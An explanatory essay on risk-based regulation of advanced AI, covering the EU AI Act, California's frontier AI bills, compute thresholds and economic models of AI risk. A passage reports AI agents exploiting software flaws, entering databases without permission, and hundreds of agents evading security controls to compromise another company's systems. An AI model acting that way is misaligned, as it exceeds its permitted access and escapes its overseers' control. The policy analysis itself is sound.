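# Risk-based regulation of advanced AI and the safety measures it puts first

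## What does it mean to regulate AI by managing its risks?

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence sets a developer's duties according to the harm its AI system could do. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes the principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules." This approach assumes that AI has benefits and that people will keep using it. Developers must find out what could go wrong, make it less likely or less severe, and limit or delay a system's release if the remaining risk is too high. The European Union has passed a law of this kind, and US legislators have proposed several.

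Risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's general AI law of 2024, defines it similarly. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, explains that formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would cause. A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a thousand people therefore equals a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a million, since each comes to one expected injury. Many people would not treat the two alike, and a regulator does not have to. A bigger problem is that the calculation needs a probability. Ebers keeps the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which can be estimated from statistics, and uncertainty, where nobody can quantify the effects. Much of what worries people about advanced AI is uncertainty in Knight's sense, although lawmakers call it risk.

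A mitigation, or safety measure, is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. Proportionality is the principle that a duty should be no heavier than the risk justifies. It binds the EU's own legislature, because Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars the Union from doing more than the treaties' aims require. Risk rules can exist without proportionality. Kaminski gives the example of the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to food law in 1958. It effectively banned any additive that research showed might cause cancer, with no room to weigh a tiny danger against the additive's usefulness.

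### The cycle, with a medicine as the example

Risk management is a repeating cycle of six steps: identify, analyse, evaluate, treat, monitor and review. Suppose a company has a new blood thinner that prevents strokes. (The figures here are invented.) It first identifies the possible harms. The obvious one is bleeding, and those most at risk are old people, people whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, and people on certain other medicines. Then it analyses the risk. In a trial, 60 in every 10,000 patients have a serious bleed within a year, and 40 of those 60 have weak kidneys. To evaluate that result, the company compares it with a criterion set beforehand. Say the regulator accepts no more than 30 serious bleeds per 10,000 patients for a drug that prevents this many strokes. Sixty is too many, so the company treats the risk by halving the dose for patients with weak kidneys. When it runs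 the trial again, their bleeds drop from 40 to 8. The residual risk is now 28 per 10,000, and the regulator approves the drug.

Monitoring starts when doctors first prescribe the drug. After a year, their reports show that bleeds are concentrated among patients who also take a common antibiotic, a group the trial had left out. The company and the regulator review the old analysis in light of the new numbers and add a warning. If no warning brought the rate back under 30, they would withdraw the drug.

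A company must give the US Food and Drug Administration satisfactory data on a drug's safety and efficacy before it can sell the drug. Kaminski found no true licensing of this kind in the AI laws and bills she compared in 2023. Somebody chose the limit of 30 rather than deriving it from a trial.

### Why rules by use miss general-purpose models

Many AI systems, like drugs, have a stated purpose, such as ranking job applicants or reading X-rays, so their makers know whom to test them on. Legislators can sort such systems by use, as the AI Act does with tiers that run from prohibited to minimal risk. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because the same model drafts letters, writes code and answers chemistry questions. It reaches the public through a chat window or through an interface that lets other companies build it into their products.

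Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that rules for particular sectors would leave some of the most severe dangers uncovered, partly because a model's abilities can surprise its developer. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared rather suddenly. Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. The argument holds either way, because abilities also grow after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems, and customers can fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. A developer who tests only on release day may therefore be testing a weaker system than the one people use a year later.

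Safeguards are also hard to enforce. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get round the refusals. Often the request doesn't reveal whether its purpose is harmful, since companies and propagandists both want persuasive copy. Models can also spread beyond their intended users. In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and within a week other people had posted them on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT from LLaMA. Rules for regulated sectors such as hospitals and banks will not cover a criminal who has a copy of a model.

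The duties therefore have to begin with the developer, at least for the most capable models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines a frontier model roughly as a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. They stress that the models meeting this definition change over time, and their examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, have all long since been overtaken. Anderljung and colleagues used a slightly different test, whether a model *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and admitted that it was too imprecise to put into a statute.

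The paper proposed a cycle much like the one for medicines. Developers would assess a model for dangerous capabilities and controllability before release. Outside experts would also scrutinise it. The results would determine how the developer could deploy the model, anywhere from without restriction to not at all. After release, the developer would keep monitoring it and repeat the assessment when important new information came in. The paper also proposed a process for writing and updating these standards, reporting duties to keep officials informed, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which is a reason to read it with some care, since licensing can shut out newcomers. Still, the paper concluded that voluntary self-regulation would probably not be enough.

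In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU finished its AI Act in 2024, after legislators added a category for general-purpose models during negotiations. Providers of those models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Ebers, whose research received support from the technology trade body CCIA Europe, thinks this addition was a mistake. He argues that truly risk-based law regulates applications, whatever the underlying technology, so that it treats equivalent dangers alike and does not go out of date. That principle is sound when somebody downstream controls the use and is responsible for it. It offers little help in the cases that worried Anderljung and colleagues, where nobody downstream has that control and responsibility.

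### Rules or principles

A law can set requirements for AI developers as specific rules or broad principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Schuett and colleagues give AI examples of both. A rule would require developers to test each frontier system for dangerous capabilities using a specified protocol, while a principle would say only that such systems should be safe and secure. Officials who write a rule decide in advance what developers should do, whereas a principle lets the company decide and officials then judge whether it decided well.

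Compliance with rules is easy to check, and companies know what is required of them. But rules become outdated, and firms learn to follow their wording without serving their purpose. The chapter gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran far cleaner in official emissions tests than on the road. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but they take more work to enforce, and it can be unclear who was responsible when something goes wrong.

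Schuett and colleagues suggest that policymakers choose between specific rules and high-level principles by asking how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' interests already match the public's. They treat the choice as a matter of degree and make it separately for each requirement. To decide whether the legislature, an agency or a standards body should fill in the detail, they ask who has the expertise, how easily each body can update its text, where its interests lie, and whether the bodies higher up can supervise those below.

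The 2024 chapter recommended that regulation of frontier AI begin with principles, because nobody understood the risks well, most safety practices were immature, and the people best able to improve them worked for the developers. The developers were also few and very rich, so they could cope with some legal uncertainty. The chapter proposed a broad duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, close supervision by regulators and independent evaluators, and an urgent build-up of expertise in government. The law would become more rule-like as good practice emerged. A few requirements could be rules from the start, such as the categories of information that developers must report.

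Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if they fail. The assumptions about regulators seem the weakest. Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, which they concede is a problem under either approach, since a company that would bend a principle to suit itself would also game a rule. The advice therefore depends on officials who can read a company's safety argument and tell the company when it is inadequate. Schuett and colleagues believe that judging such arguments is much easier than writing detailed rules. They may be right, but principles enforced by a weak regulator come close to self-regulation. Kaminski makes a related complaint that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, leaves companies to interpret words like "fairness", which they may do in their own favour.

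Nuclear power is an awkward precedent because American regulators moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles. They began doing so in the 1990s, when it had become clear that the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. But they had started with more expertise than the industry, because the US military developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators are starting with less expertise.

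### Lawsuits, rights and harms without a number

Risk-based rules apply before anyone is hurt. Under liability law, the older approach to dangerous products, an injured person can sue afterward, and the prospect of paying makes manufacturers careful. According to Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, AI harms fit badly into ordinary litigation because they tend to be widespread, hard to trace to a cause and sometimes still in the future. A rights-based law gives each person a claim that holds even if the injury is rare and everyone else benefits greatly. The GDPR, for instance, restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and lets people contest the ones it permits.

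A case that Kaminski discusses shows how these approaches differ. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that American health systems and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs and treated them as a measure of medical need. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them healthier than they were. This cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. Under liability law, a patient would have to learn that the software had passed her over, prove that she was worse off for it, and work out whether to sue the vendor, the insurer or the hospital. If she won, she would get compensation. With a right to contest, she could demand that someone reconsider her case. Under risk regulation, the developer tests the system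 across the population and replaces the faulty measure, which helps later patients but gives her no remedy. This is roughly what the researchers asked for, since they wanted the algorithm improved rather than abandoned.

Kaminski accepts that there are good reasons for at least some risk regulation of AI, but she objects that calling a harm a "risk" already decides much about how it will be treated. In a risk calculation, harms that can be counted, such as crashes or wrong doses, crowd out harms that can't, such as a loss of dignity or autonomy. She cites a scholar's observation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify them. Numbers can also hide policy choices. When US regulators had to turn animal studies of carcinogens in food into limits for humans, they settled on a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific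 but was largely a policy judgement. And because the analysis adds up effects over a population, a large benefit to many people can outweigh a grave injury to a few, which rights are supposed to prevent.

Defenders of risk regulation reply that an assessment can cover rights too. Ebers distinguishes a plain risk assessment from an impact assessment, which looks at wider effects on users, society and the environment. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Kaminski herself cites Alessandro Mantelero, who argues that risk regulation can and should protect human rights.

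This answers the charge of neglect, since an assessor who has to write about discrimination cannot leave it out. It does less to settle how such harms should be weighed. The draft AI Act called for tests against "probabilistic thresholds", and it is hard to say what probability of unlawful discrimination would count as a pass. Ebers concedes that a rights-based approach may work better where harms are hard to measure, and that risk rules usually need other rules beside them, so the two approaches are closer than they first appear.

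The objection is different for the catastrophes that frontier rules mainly address, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Mass death clearly counts as a harm, but its probability is unknown. Kaminski notes that complex systems tend to produce many tiny events and a few enormous ones, which past experience does little to predict. Part of her criticism would hold even if assessors could measure everything. Lawmakers who choose risk regulation usually assume that a technology will be used once its problems are fixed, and they seldom ask whether to ban it.

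## How does managing risk differ from banning AI or leaving it alone?

Some people want to ban one line of AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would end once scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, both signed. The signatories accepted that AI tools might bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

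Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A pause is milder than a permanent ban because work stops only for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition.

Risk-based regulation is a form of conditional permission, in which a developer may go ahead if it can show that the residual risk is acceptable. The 2025 statement is similar in that it would also let work proceed on evidence of safety. The main difference is that under the statement nobody builds the AI it covers until that evidence exists, whereas under conditional permission developers keep building and testing, and a regulator judges each new model.

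Advocates of deregulation think going slowly is the greater danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder." Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. That year Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. Steve Padilla, a California state senator with an AI bill of his own, told reporters he couldn't think of anything more "irresponsible or stupid" at that point, according to Axios' *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* (2025). The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. Few deregulators want to exempt AI from the law. They would mostly rely on existing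 rules, such as those against fraud and negligence, and on courts to apply them after something has gone wrong.

The fourth position focuses less on the model and more on the society around it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on the growth of AI's capabilities. They chart how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI chief executives rank high on the first and low on the second, for instance when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and his co-authors rank high on both. They want a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected part. Two of them had set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*,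 published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

Resilience means that people can withstand a harm and recover from it. A hospital that can run on paper when its computers fail is resilient, and so is a software company that can patch a flaw within hours. These defences work even if an attacker used a stolen or foreign model, whereas duties on American or European developers can't guarantee protection against such models. Resilience can accompany any of the other three policies, but it fails if a catastrophe leaves nobody to recover.

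### What delay costs

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI-designed drug would save 12,000 lives a year. During a three-month safety review, 3,000 people the drug would have saved would die, although nobody could name them. A harmful product has identifiable victims who complain and sue, so an official who fears blame has a reason to be too cautious. The company has a reason to move too quickly because it earns nothing while it waits. A sensible comparison has to count both the people harmed by unsafe products and the people harmed by delay.

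Managing risk also requires counting only the benefits that a rule would delay. If a regulator holds back a new model, people keep the old one, so they lose only the new model's added benefits. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's medical and business tools in use and give up whatever superintelligence would have added. That loss might be enormous, since enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure most diseases, but it isn't the whole value of AI.

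In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. The country that adopts AI fastest may therefore not gain the most from it. Jackson defends risk management on this basis as part of national competition, which is a useful answer to people who think safety rules put a country at a disadvantage.

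Rules can also unintentionally keep products from people. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) mentions, in listing a related report, that AI companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. Safety law isn't necessarily the cause, since privacy law, competition law and commercial priorities can also delay a launch.

Regulators have to make these decisions before they know much. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responded in 2025 with SB 53, a law that lets AI companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. The law is partly a way to gather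 information for later laws, which is sensible if serious harms arrive slowly enough for officials to use what they learn.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a new model would bring benefits worth 100, and a catastrophe would do harm worth 10,000. The chance of catastrophe is 2% without safeguards. The developer can add safeguards that cost 15, but it is unclear how well they work. For simplicity, the benefit counts in full in every case.

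| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Cost of safeguards | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2% | 200 | 0 | −100 |
| Safeguards that work well | 0.2% | 20 | 15 | +65 |
| Safeguards that work poorly | 1% | 100 | 15 | −15 |

Keeping the model off the market is worth zero, which is better than releasing it with no safeguards or with poor ones, even though poor safeguards halve the danger. After the developer has paid for safeguards, 85 of the benefit remains, so the release breaks even when the chance of harm is 0.85%, which makes the expected loss 85 too.

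A regulator who follows this calculation will permit the model at 0.2% and refuse it at 1%. Conditional permission can therefore lead to a pause, which lasts until the developer finds better safeguards or better evidence about its existing ones. The regulator needs the power to refuse, because without it the regulator can only collect reports.

We can use the same numbers to decide when to wait. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to work well or poorly, and nobody yet knows which. The average chance of catastrophe is then 0.6%, and releasing the model now is worth 100 − 15 − 60 = 25. If the developer spends a year finding out, the delay reduces the benefit of release by 10. The release is then worth 55 if the safeguards work well. If they work poorly, the developer cancels the release, which leaves a value of 0. Waiting is therefore worth 27.5 on average, slightly more than releasing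 now. But if the delay reduces the benefit by 20, waiting is worth only 22.5, and releasing now is better. The two options are equal when the reduction is 15. How long to wait therefore depends on how much benefit would be lost and how much anyone would learn, and there is little reason to pause if nobody would learn anything.

The sum treats a catastrophe as a large financial loss, but a company can't reverse human extinction or recall a model once copies have spread. People who would accept a repairable loss may reasonably refuse an irreparable one of the same expected size. The sum also leaves out who bears the loss. Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit of 100 but can lose at most 1,000, because that is all the company is worth. Its expected gain without safeguards is 100 − 20 = 80, so it releases a model that leaves society 100 worse off on average. Liability law can't fully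 correct this, since a bankrupt company can't pay the remaining 9,000.

The biggest unknown in this calculation is the probability. One expert may put the chance with safeguards at 0.1% and another at 10%, which changes the result from +75 to −915. Averaging the two estimates hides the hundredfold disagreement. To use this calculation, a regulator needs evidence on whether the chance is above or below the break-even point. Where to set an acceptable level, and who should set it, is a separate question.

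### What two economic models conclude

Economists have done this calculation more carefully. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In a simple version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society runs the AI for a while, then switches it off and keeps the income it has reached.

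Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but puts 1% of the value of everyone's life at stake. It is therefore worth continuing until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In symbols, society stops when

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g / δ

where c is consumption, u(c) is the well-being it gives, u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more of it, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Jones starts the left-hand side at about six, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. It rises as people get richer, because each further purchase matters less to them while they have more to lose by dying.

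How long society should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would end up about 55 times richer if they survived, but there is a one-in-three chance that everyone would die along the way. If extra money loses value somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two rather than one), society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and about a 4% risk that everyone dies. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

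So medical benefits are the strongest reason to take risks with AI, and higher incomes alone are a fairly weak one. The model is less useful to a regulator choosing between safeguards, because in this version society can only run the AI or switch it off. The 1% figure is also an assumption rather than a measurement.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study how fast to adopt a technology when people can learn about its dangers. In their model, many industries choose between an old technology and a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether people will eventually misuse the new technology, which would cause damage in proportion to its productivity. A disaster looks less likely as time passes without one, but an industry that has already switched may be unable to switch back.

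Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Surprisingly, if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm and learning about the risk first is more valuable. Companies left alone adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A uniform tax across industries helps but generally doesn't fix the problem, because the dangers differ from one industry to another.

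This supports conditional permission with a slow start, and it contradicts the common argument that rapid progress leaves no time for caution. One weakness is that people in the basic model learn simply by waiting, whereas some problems with AI appear only when many people use it, so a little early use may be worth some risk. Another is that the model slows the use of AI industry by industry, but a general-purpose AI model isn't confined to one industry, a difficulty Anderljung and colleagues raised.

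### If nobody can show that the risk is low enough

People who favour prohibition can accept all of this and still object that no developer could show that a superintelligent system falls below the break-even point. Statistics support this objection. A regulator would need about 350 independent releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the chance of one is under 0.85% per release. Those releases would also have to resemble the next one, but developers build new frontier models to do things the last one couldn't.

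Regulators of other dangerous technologies estimate the risk of an accident without waiting for a long safety record. They break the accident into steps and estimate how likely each one is. For a biological attack, an assessor might ask whether the model gives useful help, whether a user can get past its safeguards, and whether that user could then make and release a weapon. This is better than guessing the overall risk, but it still leaves a lot of room for error, because a mistake in one step carries through to the final estimate and the assessor may have missed another route to an attack.

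A stronger reply is that conditional permission already handles the case, because a developer who bears the burden of proof and can't meet it doesn't get permission. The objection then applies to regulators who permit a model because nobody has proved it dangerous. Many laws have this weakness, but it isn't a reason to give up on the principle.

A ban also depends on evidence. Enforcing it requires deciding whether a given system counts as superintelligent, which takes roughly the kind of tests that prohibitionists distrust. It also requires finding out whether other countries are complying. A ban has residual risk too, since the world still faces most of the danger if one country stops and its rivals don't.

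Even so, the objection is strong when applied to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and each generation repeats the process. A test of today's model is weak evidence about a system several rounds later that no human designed. A regulator who took the burden of proof seriously might therefore refuse permission for this work for some time, which would be very like a pause.

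### If speculative risks block real benefits

The opposite complaint is that risk regulation lets imagined disasters outweigh benefits that people can have now. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) separates observable risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goals. It says the "intelligence explosion", the idea that self-improving AI would suddenly race ahead, has gone sixty years without empirical validation. The article calls for attention to the observable harms, not for deregulation, but deregulators can use its distinction to support their case.

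In the worked example, if somebody puts the harm from a catastrophe at 10 million rather than 10,000, the break-even chance falls from 0.85% to 0.00085%, and no test could show that a model meets it. Anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome can then block any product. Nothing in expected-value reasoning prevents this, so lawmakers need some rule about how much evidence a danger needs before it counts.

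Events since 2025 have weakened the factual half of the complaint. GovAI notes that once-hypothetical dangers are now documented, with models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a technology lawyer describes an incident in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's systems. The agents were OpenAI's, and the company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident means that "AI agents escaping their developers' control" is no longer a speculative danger, though it was far from human extinction and doesn't establish how likely something worse is.

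The promised benefits are forecasts too. We can't yet observe a cure that a future model might discover or an attack it might enable, so it would be odd to demand a track record for one and not the other. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about bottlenecks, and hospitals and companies take years to reorganize around a new tool, then holding a model back for three months probably sacrifices less than its developer expects. Many harms also need time and organization, which should ease some of the fears. This is less reassuring about software attacks, where an attacker needs nobody's cooperation.

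Under risk-based regulation, heavier restrictions need stronger evidence. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is far less of a burden on a company than a ban, so regulators can require it on weaker evidence than they would need to make the company stop altogether. Regulators can't guarantee that they will always stop the right models, and they will delay some useful ones.

### Two California bills

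California's legislature opened its new session on December 7, 2026 with more than a dozen AI bills, and two of them show lawmakers pursuing risk management and a pause together. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that combines a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI with safety standards, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. The moratorium is in SB 11 and appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that he proposed a temporary pause on recursive self-improvement.

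SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would control the pace of AI research instead. Developers of frontier models would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent verifiers would check the figures. Newsweek reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power used for frontier research, delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, and make companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk. Focal News reports that the office could intervene when progress is accelerating so fast that it might threaten security or the developers' ability to control their systems.

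The bill covers internal use because a model can speed up research inside a company long before any customer sees it, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late.

The two bills differ mainly in their default. SB 27 lets research continue until officials find a reason to slow it, while SB 11 begins by stopping research on self-improvement. But Mowshowitz (2026), who supports SB 27, finds in *RTFB*, his close reading of the bill, that it could lead to speed limits on capabilities and even absolute limits, with the government deciding how they change over time. He says that the bill could slow progress a great deal and that this is its purpose. If officials set the limit at zero for a while, the result would be hard to tell from a moratorium.

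Mowshowitz also gives an example of the evidence dilemma. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed such a bill because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He still sees that danger, but he now thinks that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that waiting is worse. His judgement depends on that forecast, so readers who expect self-improvement to be slower or more limited have less reason to accept the bill's drawbacks.

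Another design problem is that a cap on the share of computing power that goes to research doesn't cap the amount. A company that doubles its data centres can double its research and stay within the same percentage, which gives it a reason to expand. Mowshowitz reports that the AI commentator known as Roon, who likes other parts of SB 27, also has doubts about capping the share.

Some of the politicians involved support elements of both risk management and a pause. McNerney also wrote SB 813, a law for independent assessment of AI risks that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Becker's bill contains no automatic halt, but he wants the state to be able to cap explosive growth in capabilities and "throttle it back", as he put it in Focal News' *California Lawmakers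 Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

Some leading developers have said they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the same gathering that he would like more time, but that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical rivals building the same technology was very hard to reach.

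The condition matters more than the endorsement, because a company that pauses alone gives up its profits, and if a rival releases a similar model a month later, the public is hardly any safer. Each company can therefore sincerely prefer a general pause and still refuse to start one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at Becker's press conference, described the same pressure when he said that companies were skipping even basic safety practices because none would risk falling behind (quoted by White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A law that binds all the competitors at once removes that excuse within its territory, but it can't bind a laboratory in China.

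Some companies are now asking for such laws. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December 2026 that governments would need to define the "safe frontier" for AI development in law during 2027, and that industry standards were not enough on their own. In a white paper summarized by Newsweek, Microsoft recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, graduated safeguards on automated AI research, and international cooperation. Under these conditional limits, Microsoft could still build most of what it wants.

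A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it yet. If it passed as written, it could block parts of the California bills before officials had used them.

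## Which AI models and companies should carry the duties?

Each of these laws and bills has to define whom it binds. Legislators have based the definition on what people use a system for, how much computation went into training it, how large the developer is, and what the model can do in tests. EU officials can also designate individual models. Most laws combine several of these methods. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

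### The four tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by use into four tiers. The top tier, which is prohibited, includes social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse in an unrelated matter. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal but carry heavy duties. Systems in the third tier only have to disclose what they are, so a customer-service chatbot must tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves everything else, such as spam filters, largely unregulated.

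A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. A provider of a listed system can still argue that it is not high-risk because it does only a narrow procedural job, such as putting CVs into a standard format, unless the system profiles people.

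Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard for the Act only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

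Most of the rest of the Act is in force. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most other provisions followed in August 2026, when enforcement began. The prohibitions that the Omnibus added took effect on 2 December 2026. So the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added late, came into force well before the high-risk duties that the Commission proposed in 2021.

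### Counting computation

The AI Act bases duties for general-purpose models on capability rather than use. It estimates capability mainly from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* compares measuring compute to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which duties apply.

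| Law | Line | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate text, speech, images or video | Providers of general-purpose models |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Providers of the most capable models |
| California's SB 53, lighter duties | 10^26 operations | "Frontier developers" |
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, full duties | 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | "Large frontier developers" |

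The lowest figure comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, and it is indicative rather than a strict cut-off. New York's law originally had a similar compute threshold, but it also required that the computation cost at least $100 million, and it covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

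A common approximation shows where a given model falls:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and in that case only the active ones count. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs

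6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This amount of training compute is 3.6 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens.

The figure can also be estimated from hardware. A company using 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but running at 40% of that speed in practice, would finish this training run in about 42 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the training dates could check the company's figure, but companies seldom publish either.

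### What the most capable models actually use

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

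backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes that the company later confirmed that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, said he had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models. He now thinks that several of them were under 10^26. If someone who follows the subject this closely can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator can't rely on outside estimates to decide who is above a line.

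The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so a model that uses "considerably less" than 10^26 can still exceed it. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore probably fall between the two thresholds. The EU presumes that such models pose systemic risk, while California doesn't count them as frontier models.

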